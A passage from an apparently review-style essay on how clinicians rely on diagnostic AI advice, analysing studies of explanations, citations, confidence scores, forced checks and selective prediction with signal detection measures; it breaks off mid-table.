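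The best support for this reply comes from research on rare diseases, not rare software errors. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss a larger share of cancers as cancer becomes less common, and only about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have it. Doctors may likewise miss a larger share of a system's mistakes when those mistakes are rare. The Swedish heart tracings are consistent with this. The computer was wrong in only 9% of its diagnoses of the two rhythm disorders, but doctors left 40% of those errors uncorrected, slightly more than the share of planted errors that radiologists followed in Pesapane's experiment. The tasks differ too much for a proper comparison, but the Swedish figure doesn't suggest that doctors catch uncommon errors more easily.

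Even if the reply is correct, more accurate software can still be safer for patients. Suppose one system is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases and clinicians catch 60% of its errors, so 40 reach patients. Another is wrong in 10 of every 1,000 cases, but clinicians have relaxed so much that they catch only 10% of its errors, so 9 reach patients. A hospital using the second system would still be wrong to count its clinicians as a safeguard, because they would miss nine out of ten of its errors.

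## The case that the fault lies in telling good advice from bad

The same clinicians often ignore good advice and follow bad advice. The English mammogram readers found fewer of the cancers that the software left unmarked, but also dismissed more of its false alarms. On the third view, we should expect this from anyone who cannot tell when a system is right. They will make both mistakes at any level of trust, so the average level matters less than whether their trust rises and falls with the quality of each piece of advice.

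Raees and Papangelis use a definition of appropriate reliance that fits this view. It requires people to be able to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. A doctor who always followed an excellent system would not meet this definition, even if few patients came to harm.

Clinicians can agree with an AI often and still fail to tell its good advice from its bad. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians and found agreement with the AI as high as 81%. But among doctors reading knee MRI scans, the odds of wrongly rejecting a correction were about seven times the odds of accepting one. The experiments appear to overlap with those that Cabitza's group pooled, so this is not independent evidence.

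### An assistant that cites its sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed test in dermatology. The team built CORA, a language model that searches medical texts before answering and displays the passages it used. Developers add such citations partly hoping that doctors will check them and catch mistakes.

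The researchers recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations, rated whether each cited passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that a famous source would not sway anyone, and did not tell the physicians that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

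Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. Overall, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The study had no comparison group, so some physicians might have corrected themselves just by looking at the question again. This probably explains little of the gain. In 44 decisions, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and no physician found the right answer on the second attempt. All 110 corrections came when CORA was right, although the questions that both got wrong may also have been harder.

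Relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 64.3% and relative self-reliance (RSR) was 64.6%. The underlying counts look much less balanced.

| Who was right at first | Physician ended right | Physician ended wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only CORA | 110 | 61 | 171 | 35.7% |
| Only the physician | 31 | 17 | 48 | 35.4% |

Physicians missed corrections and gave up right answers at almost identical rates. They missed 61 corrections and gave up 17 right answers, but they had more than three times as many chances to miss a correction. The rates show no preference for their own judgment or the system's advice, and only a modest ability to tell which was right.

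The 17 lost answers account for all but six of the 23 harmful changes. In those six cases, the physician and CORA must both have been right before the physician switched to a wrong answer. An unconvincing citation might have made some of these physicians doubt a correct answer, though the study cannot confirm this.

### When a citation seemed to support the answer

The balance between RAIR and RSR disappeared when Chanda and colleagues separated the decisions by what the physicians thought of the citations.

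| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Whether CORA's advice was right or wrong, physicians accepted most of it when it came with a citation that seemed supportive and rejected most of it when it didn't. A researcher who saw only the first result could have cited this study as proof of over-trust, and one who saw only the second, as proof of under-trust.

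It was reasonable for the physicians to use the citations as a clue. In these disagreements, they judged that the citations supported 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, so an answer that seemed supported was somewhat more likely to be right. But they relied heavily on this weak clue. Chanda's group suggests that a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and that physicians could not reliably tell when that fact was missing.

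The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The 34.8% represents 8 of 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 34.8% and 92.0%, but the true size of the gap is uncertain.

The cause of the gap is also unclear, because the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those already half persuaded by it may have read the passages more generously. In that case, the change of mind would have led to the favorable rating. Chanda's group proposes an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely share their topic.

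The researchers also used only the 45.5% of questions in their collection for which the search software rated the evidence it found as sufficient. CORA's mistakes may therefore have come with more relevant-looking passages than they would in ordinary use.

### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates people's ability to judge advice from their general willingness to take it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to disagreements between a person and an AI.

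Suppose that each piece of conflicting advice strikes a doctor as more or less plausible. Right advice seems more plausible on average, but some wrong advice is convincing and some right advice looks odd. The doctor accepts whatever passes a certain threshold of plausibility. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average plausibility of right and wrong advice, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, shows how readily the doctor accepts advice of either kind. Researchers can calculate both from the shares of advice accepted:

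d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. RAIR is the share of right advice that doctors accept, and 1 minus RSR is the share of wrong advice they accept. A doctor with a d′ of zero cannot tell right advice from wrong. A doctor with a positive c tends to reject advice, and one with a negative c tends to accept it.

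Suppose four doctors each disagree with a system 100 times, and each time either the doctor or the system is right. The first three doctors are equally good at judging the system's advice but differ in how readily they accept it.

| Doctor | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Errors if the system is right 50 times | Errors if the system is right 80 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (d′ = 1, c = 0.5) | 50% | 16% | 33 | 43 |
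| Neutral (d′ = 1, c = 0) | 69% | 31% | 31 | 31 |
| Trusting (d′ = 1, c = −0.5) | 84% | 50% | 33 | 23 |
| Better judge (d′ = 2, c = 0) | 84% | 16% | 16 | 16 |

When the system is right in half of the disagreements, making the cautious doctor more trusting only replaces one kind of error with another. Making the doctor better at telling good advice from bad halves the total number of errors. This situation best suits the third view.

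When the system is right in 80 of the 100 cases, the level of trust matters a great deal. The trusting doctor makes about half as many errors as the cautious one, and copying the system every time would do slightly better, with 20 errors. But the doctor who is better at telling good advice from bad still makes the fewest errors.

The physicians who used CORA were closer to this second situation. Their d′ works out at 0.74 and their c at almost exactly zero. A d′ of 0.74 means that a physician who saw a right and a wrong piece of advice side by side would find the right one more plausible about 70% of the time. The physicians ended up right in 141 of the 219 disagreements with CORA where one side was right, but would have been right in 171 if they had always copied it.

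This result also supports the view that clinicians trust software too little. But more trust could not have raised these physicians' scores much above CORA's. Under the same model, the best possible threshold would have given them about 172 right answers, one more than copying CORA. With a d′ of 2, they would have got about 184 right without trusting CORA more overall.

### Weak discrimination in other experiments

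The same calculation is possible for other experiments in which people answered before they saw the advice.

| Task | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice resisted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease questions with CORA | 64% | 65% | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Prostate scans | 27% | 89% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Six pooled medical experiments | 33–36% | 82–86% | 0.5–0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ten pooled datasets, four of them medical | 34% | 80% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

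The prostate figures come from the experiment by Chen and colleagues, and Cabitza and colleagues pooled the six medical experiments. The last row comes from Berger and colleagues, who combined more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Dermatologists assessed possible skin cancers and doctors looked for lesions during colonoscopies, while other participants tried to spot deepfakes or fake hotel reviews.

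Clinicians' willingness to accept advice ranged from neutral with CORA to very cautious with the prostate scans, but they were consistently weak at telling good advice from bad. These values are rough, partly because pooling people with different thresholds for accepting advice makes them look worse at judging it than they are individually. Still, clinicians who trusted the system more did not seem much better or worse at knowing when to trust it.

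Doctors may not always be poor at telling good advice from bad. In Cabitza's experiments, doctors reading spinal X-rays accepted far more of the right advice than doctors reading knee scans, and the two groups resisted wrong advice almost equally often, in about 88% and 89% of cases. Their d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, was about 2 for the X-rays and 0.2 for the knee scans, although only seven specialists read the X-rays.

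Berger's group also simulated a scheme in which nobody has to judge advice. A person and the AI each decide alone, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The simulation combined judgments that people had made without AI. The scheme beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

Berger and colleagues attribute the difference to people's poor discrimination and their reluctance to take advice. Their pooled figures suggest that reluctance mattered more. The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.5. That is hardly better than the score of the people who saw the advice, and the main difference was that the tie-breakers sided with the AI more often.

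Which weakness does more harm depends on how accurate the person is compared with the system. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%, so people could have gained a lot just by accepting more advice. In an experiment on whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so they would have gained little by accepting more advice and more by getting better at telling good advice from bad.

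### Who decides how much trust is right

These calculations assume that someone can say how much trust a system deserves. *Between map and maze* (Piehl, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 82 papers on health professionals' trust in AI, challenges this assumption. Eleven of the papers mentioned overtrust or undertrust. The review argues that these terms and "appropriate trust" imply that there is a right amount of trust for each system, and that the literature leaves open who defines that amount.

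The omission matters because people judge a system by different standards. A developer may judge it by its accuracy on stored images, and a manager by its regulatory clearance. A doctor may care more about who will be liable for a mistake, and a nurse about whether the alerts help on a busy night. If researchers adopt the developer's standard without saying so, they count the nurse's hesitation as under-trust and treat it as a fault in the nurse that training or better explanations should fix.

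Piehl and colleagues also argue that a system's trustworthiness depends partly on the people and institutions around it and is not a fixed property of the software. A doctor may doubt a well-tested model because it conflicts with how the ward works, or because the hospital has handled earlier technology badly. Some papers in the review describe this kind of distrust as healthy. Asking the doctor to recalibrate would then leave the real problem unsolved and shift responsibility away from the developer and the hospital.

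It can be hard to judge how much trust a system deserves. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 physicians to score and rank language models' and human doctors' analyses of nine clinical cases. Physicians generally saw models with higher scores on standard medical tests as more capable, but each further gain in test scores raised their opinion less. This could mean that they underestimate the best models. It could equally mean that the tests reward things that matter little in practice, since Xu's group argues that physicians also care about whether a model's reasoning fits real clinical work.

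Piehl's criticism applies better to research on attitudes than to research on reliance. Piehl and colleagues selected papers mainly by looking for "trust" or a related word in the title, so their review would have missed many experiments that record what clinicians do with advice. They object to treating a measurement as the whole of trustworthiness, but they do not want researchers to give up measurement.

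### Trustworthy institutions instead of more trust

Piehl's group cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argued before today's diagnostic systems existed that public debate focuses too much on how much people trust and too little on whether anyone deserves it. In the lectures excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) rejects "a blind rush to place more trust" as an answer to public suspicion. Trusting others helps people only if they place their trust well. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gives examples of misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust: investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine exposed children to measles.

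O'Neill also doubts that surveys of trust can help. They record one attitude towards a whole group, such as doctors, but people sensibly judge particular doctors and particular claims. O'Neill might trust a family doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack. Asking radiologists whether they trust "the AI" has the same defect.

O'Neill's remedy is to make institutions trustworthy and have them supply evidence that outsiders can use. Publishing more information is not enough, because people may be unable to assess it. O'Neill gives the example of consent forms that patients sign without understanding. Naming sources is not enough either, because a claim can cite a source without anyone having checked the claim. When CORA disagreed with physicians who had been right, the physicians had the cited passages in front of them and still saw support for nearly half of its wrong answers.

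O'Neill favours "intelligent accountability", in which independent people with enough time and experience examine an institution's work and report on it. For a diagnostic system, a hospital could have outside experts test the software on the hospital's own patients, then tell staff where it fails. Unlike a nurse on a night shift, a hospital can discover that a sepsis model raises four times as many false alarms in one hospital as in another, and it can change the alarm threshold or withdraw the model.

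Better systems would make misplaced trust less harmful, because users would have fewer errors to catch, but users would still need to judge individual pieces of advice. If software is right in 90% of cases, a radiologist still has to decide whether a given scan belongs to the other 10%. Knowing the overall figure does not necessarily change behavior either, as Agarwal and colleagues found when they told radiologists how accurate their AI was. Reports on the kinds of cases a system tends to get wrong would help users judge its advice more than a single accuracy figure would.

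### What researchers can count

Researchers can answer part of Piehl's objection without deciding how much trust a system deserves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this by counting missed corrections and abandoned right answers in cases with a known answer.

The questions in the CORA experiment came from medical exams with official answers, so the 61 missed corrections and 17 abandoned right answers were mistakes whether a developer, a nurse or a regulator counted them. Piehl's objection is harder to answer for sepsis and other conditions that have no agreed reference standard.

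Even when the counts are undisputed, people must still choose which errors to accept. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses signal detection to assess how well people check AI-assisted work, and defines over-reliance as a threshold "too lenient for the stakes". Applying that definition requires someone to judge the stakes. If the physicians had copied CORA in every disagreement, they would have gained the 61 corrections they missed and lost the 31 right answers they defended. Copying would have been the better policy unless adopting one of CORA's errors was at least about twice as harmful as missing one of its corrections.

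How readily doctors should accept a system's advice depends on the harm each kind of error does. Missing a melanoma can kill a patient, while an unnecessary biopsy usually leaves a small scar. A hospital worried about lawsuits, a doctor with a long waiting list and a patient with a family history of skin cancer could reasonably weigh these harms differently, and would then disagree about how readily to accept the same system's advice.

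## Which interventions calibrate trust and which only raise it

An intervention calibrates trust if it helps clinicians tell right advice from wrong. One that only raises trust makes them accept more of both.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) can show whether an intervention calibrated trust or only raised it, but medical researchers often report neither. Without these measures, readers have to rely on weaker evidence, such as how often clinicians agreed with a system when it was wrong.

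### Explanations

Developers add explanations so that clinicians can check the software's diagnoses. If the explanation for a melanoma diagnosis is that the mole has grey patterns, a dermatologist who sees no grey can reject the diagnosis. This works only if the explanation matches how the software reached the diagnosis and wrong diagnoses come with explanations that look wrong.

Many explanations do not match what the software did. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations often come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the original. A heatmap shows which part of an image affected the result, but not why. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the marked area will probably assume that the software used it, even if the software was responding to a ruler or a surgical pen mark.

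Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this with software that uses dermatologists' own terms to name the features it has detected and marks where they are. In their experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of moles and melanomas while seeing the AI's diagnosis, and later did so again for the same images with the explanation added. Accuracy here is the average of two percentages, the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that the clinicians identified correctly.

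| | AI diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Most of these clinicians had also diagnosed images without any AI, with an accuracy of 66.2%. Seeing the AI's diagnosis therefore raised accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding the explanation raised it by less than one more, a difference that could be due to chance.

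The paper reports that explanations raised trust by 17.5% and clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, but these figures overstate the change. Average trust rose only from about 6.7 to 6.95 on the 10-point scale, or roughly 3.5%. The 17.5% figure seems to be an average of the percentage changes for each image, which exaggerates increases because a change from 4 to 8 counts as a 100% rise and the reverse as only a 50% fall.

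Explanations did not clearly help clinicians tell the AI's right diagnoses from its wrong ones. Assuming the AI was right about 80% of the time, as its test results suggest, explanations raised clinicians' agreement with it by about two percentage points when it was right and by nearly five when it was wrong. The increase for wrong diagnoses was not statistically significant, so explanations may not have worsened over-reliance, but nothing suggests that they reduced it.

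A newer version of the software, which was more accurate and showed only its highest-confidence explanation, did improve dermatologists' accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanations, although 20 of them did worse.

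Part of this gain may have come from looking at the same images a second time. Because the AI was more accurate than the dermatologists, part may also have come from agreeing with the AI slightly more often, in about 87% of readings with explanations and 86% without. Explanations also took more attention. Eye-tracking showed that dermatologists fixed their gaze on a case about 17% more often with an explanation, whether or not they agreed with the AI.

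#### Explanations that should have exposed a bad model

Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan ran an easier test of explanations in 2023, asking 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients struggling to breathe had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI's predictions came from deliberately biased models. According to the university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed these models using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

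Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The Hospitalist reported how far their accuracy then moved, in percentage points.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations seem to have helped slightly in both rows, as an intervention that calibrates trust should. But the improvement with the biased AI was not significant, and clinicians who could see that a prediction rested on an irrelevant part of the X-ray still lost nine points. Jabbour told the magazine that the team had expected participants to notice this. Radiologists might have understood the explanations better than these clinicians.

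#### Trust and accuracy can move separately

Earlier findings are mixed even on whether explanations raise trust. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found ten studies with practising clinicians published by March 2023. Explanations raised trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations raised or lowered trust depending on their form. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one had only two physicians.

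In a study by Gaube and colleagues, marks on chest X-rays made emergency and internal medicine doctors more accurate but had no clear effect on radiologists. Trust hardly changed in either group, which illustrates why measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring performance.

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested software that lets doctors explore the reasons for a risk prediction, for instance by viewing the trend in a laboratory value. Sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians felt more confident with it and found the work less demanding, but they were no more accurate. Senior doctors spent slightly longer on each case, partly because they used the extra information to challenge the prediction. Such checking might help with a system that made more mistakes.

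The best evidence that explanations can protect clinicians from wrong advice comes from the mammogram experiment by Pesapane's team. Heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists gave up a correct grade for wrong advice, which implies that RSR, the share of correct grades they kept despite wrong advice, rose from about 66% to about 83%. But the experiment included only six radiologists and gave no matching figure for RAIR, the share of wrong grades they corrected after correct advice, so we can't tell whether they judged the advice better or just became more sceptical of all of it.

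### Visible reasoning steps

Some newer language models, which researchers call agentic, look things up and use other software while working on a question, and can display each step. In principle, a doctor can follow the steps and find the one that went wrong.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of answers to 315 cases with medical images, taken mostly from exams and textbooks. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search and image analysis, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o, which gave answers without reasoning. In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a racing heart. o3 without tools recommended adenosine, the standard drug, but o3 with tools found a guideline warning that adenosine is dangerous for people with asthma and recommended verapamil instead.

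Three American physicians judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 265 of the 315 cases (84%). But its final answer was right in only 110 cases, so in at least 155 cases they preferred reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

The physicians also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to use them. Yan's team counted an answer as trusted if a physician ranked it first. Over-reliance was the share of a model's wrong answers that physicians trusted, and aversion was the share of its right answers that they did not trust.

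| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 49 of 205 wrong answers (24%) | 67 of 245 wrong answers (27%) |
| Aversion | 5 of 110 right answers (5%) | 37 of 70 right answers (53%) |

Physicians made nearly ten times as many errors of over-reliance as of aversion. The rates, 24% and 5%, differ only about fivefold because they have different denominators and the model was usually wrong.

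The ranking also partly explains the large difference in aversion, because only one answer could come first. If both versions of o3 were right and a physician put the version with tools first, the other counted as a case of aversion, even if the physician would happily have used it. If all three answers were wrong, the one ranked first still counted as over-reliance, though a doctor in a clinic could have rejected all three.

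It is also unclear how much the visible steps contributed. Using tools improved o3's answers and also produced steps that physicians could inspect, so the physicians may just have recognised the better answers. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show the same answers with and without the steps. The physicians did not diagnose the cases themselves first, so their RAIR and RSR are unknown.

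Physicians most often trusted the model's steps because it cited literature or guidelines (119 of 265 cases). This is somewhat worrying, because citations can also make wrong answers persuasive, as they did for the physicians who used CORA. When physicians rejected the model's reasoning, they usually complained that it was repetitive and therefore slow to read. In another 15 of the 50 rejected cases, the model had found relevant evidence but misapplied it. Physicians caught those errors, but the number of similar ones they missed is unknown.

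### Stated limits

A simpler approach is to tell people in advance what a system does badly. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this on 418 members of the British public, who judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the image areas that influenced the result.

Each participant received one of five introductions to the AI. The shortest contained no examples. Three others gave example predictions in which the AI was confident, unconfident or both. The last added a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction for the same lesion.

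After each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers compared both with six measures of the AI's performance, such as the share of predictions it got right. Compared with the shortest introduction, the warning significantly changed how closely trust matched performance on three of the six measures, and how closely the accuracy estimates matched it on four. The warning made no clear difference on a general trust questionnaire. Examples had little effect, and it did not matter whether they showed the AI at its best or its worst.

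A general warning may be too vague to help with a particular case. Someone who knows that blurring can cause the AI to make errors still cannot tell whether a given photograph is blurred enough to cause one.

The set of 15 cases that people happened to see accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, while the introductions accounted for about 3%. Ventura's team took this as a sign that people respond to what they experience, but it could also reflect differences in the AI's accuracy between sets. If everyone rated their trust at 70%, those who saw an AI that was right 70% of the time would appear calibrated, and those who saw one that was right 50% of the time would be off by 20 points. The cases would then account for much of the variation even if nobody had paid attention to them.

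Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, probably because they never learned which predictions were right. They also did not have to decide what to do about a lesion, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance.

### Confidence scores

Unlike a general warning, a confidence score is specific to each case. If a system is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, and in 60% of those where it reports 60%, clinicians could accept the high-confidence advice and check the rest.

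Clinicians do not necessarily use the scores this way. In the 2024 melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the AI displayed its confidence alongside its explanations. Clinicians' average trust was 6.95 out of 10 when the AI was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain. But they were about a tenth of a point more confident in their own diagnoses when the AI was confident.

A confidence score can also be least useful when people most need it, which is when they disagree with the AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced trivia players worked with AI teammates in tournaments. On some questions, the players gave an answer, then saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI teammate wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other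 correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When players and AI disagreed, going by the AI's confidence was hardly better than chance.

The researchers blame badly calibrated scores, but even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead in a disagreement. Take the earlier example of a clinician who is right in 80% of 1,000 cases and a system that is right in 90%, and suppose the system always reports 90% confidence. In their 260 disagreements, the system is right much less often than that:

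180 ÷ (180 + 80) = 69%

If the clinician is also right 90% of the time, the clinician and the system will disagree in 180 cases, and each will be right in 90 of them. The score is still 90%, but when the two disagree, the system has only an even chance of being right. A clinician therefore has to combine the score with an honest estimate of their own accuracy, and most software doesn't help them do this.

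### A first opinion before the advice

Hospitals could ask clinicians to record their own opinion before they see the software's advice. This should reduce anchoring, and it makes clinicians look at the whole case before the software draws their attention to one part of it.

Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which committing to an answer before seeing the system's reduced over-reliance. The evidence in medicine is less encouraging, since the order made almost no difference in Pesapane's mammogram experiment.

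Recording an opinion may also make people defend it. The trivia players always answered before they saw the AI's suggestions. They were especially reluctant to correct a mistake when one of their two AI teammates shared it, and failed to take the right answer from the other teammate 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues found that stronger teams were particularly prone to this. Because everyone in the tournament answered first, there is no way to know whether they would have been more open to correction if they had seen the suggestions first.

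The main drawback is that a radiologist who must write down an opinion on every scan loses much of the time the software was supposed to save. Less time is lost where the clinician would make a full judgement anyway, as with the safety-net alert in German breast screening.

### Prompts that force a check

Explanations and confidence scores can't calibrate clinicians' trust if clinicians ignore them. Naiseh and colleagues interviewed 16 doctors and pharmacists about AI explanations for cancer prescribing, in a study described by Rosenbacke and colleagues. Some skipped the explanations because they were uninterested or in a hurry, or because they found them repetitive or too complicated. Others misread them or looked only for support for what they already thought.

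Naiseh's team then worked on possible remedies in design sessions with eight participants. The proposals included making users confirm a decision before it takes effect and showing them an alternative that challenged their usual habits. These are design proposals, not findings about what works.

Clinicians can acknowledge a prompt without taking in its meaning. In a later experiment by Jabbour's team, some participants had to tick a box before continuing, to confirm that a prediction the AI withheld could have been either positive or negative. They still missed more of the treatments that patients needed, much as if the AI had ruled those conditions out.

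Forced checks take more clinician time per prevented error as systems improve. Suppose a prompt adds 10 seconds to each of 1,000 cases and raises the share of errors that clinicians catch from 60% to 80%. If the system makes 100 errors, the prompt prevents 20, at about 8 minutes each. If it makes only 10, the prompt prevents 2, at about 83 minutes each. That may still be worthwhile if the error is a missed cancer, but clinicians who almost never find anything wrong will probably start dismissing the prompt without checking.

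Developers can limit the annoyance by prompting only in selected cases, as with the German safety-net alert. Radiologists rejected about half of those alerts, so they were evidently not accepting them automatically. But such an alert cannot help with cancers the software misses.

### Training with feedback on errors

People can learn when to trust a system if they find out when it was wrong. The trivia players usually did find out, and the share of questions they got wrong fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament. They also learned about particular AI teammates. At one stage of the game, an AI could answer without asking its human teammates, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could silence an AI that kept making mistakes, and eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so, but in 73% of cases they acted after the best moment had passed.

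Some of the improvement could have come from easier questions or better teamwork. Trivia also gives unusually good feedback, because everyone learns the right answer within a minute. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a dismissed mark was cancer, and may never hear about a patient who moved to another hospital.

Training has helped less in the medical experiments. In Chen's study, feedback on past performance did not make radiologists significantly more accurate at reading prostate scans. The feedback gave them totals but didn't show them which scans the AI had misread, so they had little chance to learn what its mistakes looked like. The physicians in Pakistan who were trained in using AI still adopted some of the errors planted in a chatbot's answers. That study had no untrained comparison group, so we don't know how many more errors they might have adopted without the training.

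Ordinary feedback from patients' outcomes can also mislead physicians. In the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians saw every patient's outcome and still believed the AI's worthless labels.

### Withholding advice that is likely to mislead

If clinicians cannot tell good advice from bad, software could help by withholding its least reliable predictions. Researchers call this selective prediction. Developers usually estimate its benefits by assuming that when the software withholds a prediction, clinicians decide as they would without AI.

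In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The patients had the same breathing problem as in the 2023 experiment and could have any combination of the three conditions. For each condition, clinicians decided whether to give the standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

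Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions or only some. Clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction. The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones, about 11% of the total withheld, to make the sorting less perfect. The results below cover only predictions that were candidates for withholding.

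| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment, so clinicians still did not behave as if the AI were absent. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or the predictions still on screen may have drawn their attention to other conditions. The change in errors matters because, for these patients, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

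The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in missed treatments. But clinicians who saw misleading predictions missed treatments as often as those who saw none, and tiredness cannot explain this because both groups treated these patients at the same stage.

When the AI withheld its predictions, clinicians who had used decision-support software at work missed treatments at a rate only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points for those who had not used it. Experience may have taught them what such systems can and cannot do, but they were also older and more likely to be physicians. Withholding predictions also made cases feel slightly harder, with average difficulty rising from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 on a four-point scale.

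Real software would have to guess which of its predictions are wrong, so it would withhold more good advice than the system in this experiment did. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and withholds its advice in 200, including 60 where it would have been wrong and 140 where it would have been right. Its remaining advice is 95% accurate, up from 90% for all its advice. Suppose also that a clinician is right 80% of the time alone, makes errors independently of the system, and has a RAIR and an RSR of 65% each.

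- In the 140 cases where the system withheld right advice, the clinician alone is wrong in 28. The advice would have corrected 65% of these, so the clinician loses about 18 corrections.
- In the 60 cases where the system withheld wrong advice, the clinician alone is right in 48. The advice would have misled the clinician in 35% of these, so withholding it prevents about 17 errors.

The gain and the loss cancel out, even though the displayed advice is more accurate. If the system withheld the same 60 wrong predictions but only 60 right ones, the clinician would lose about 8 corrections and avoid 17 errors. Withholding advice is therefore worthwhile only if the software can reliably detect its own errors. If it can, another option is to give the cases it is likely to get wrong to a clinician who works without the AI, as Agarwal's team proposed.

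### What each intervention changed

The table compares results with and without each intervention. It omits agreement with wrong advice because agreement is not the same as reliance. A blank cell means there is no figure to report.

| Intervention | Trust | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, melanoma (2024) | Up slightly | | | No clear change |
| Explanations, melanoma (2025) | | | | Up 2.8 points |
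| Explanations of a biased model | | | | No clear change |
| Marks on chest X-rays | No clear change | | | Up for non-radiologists only |
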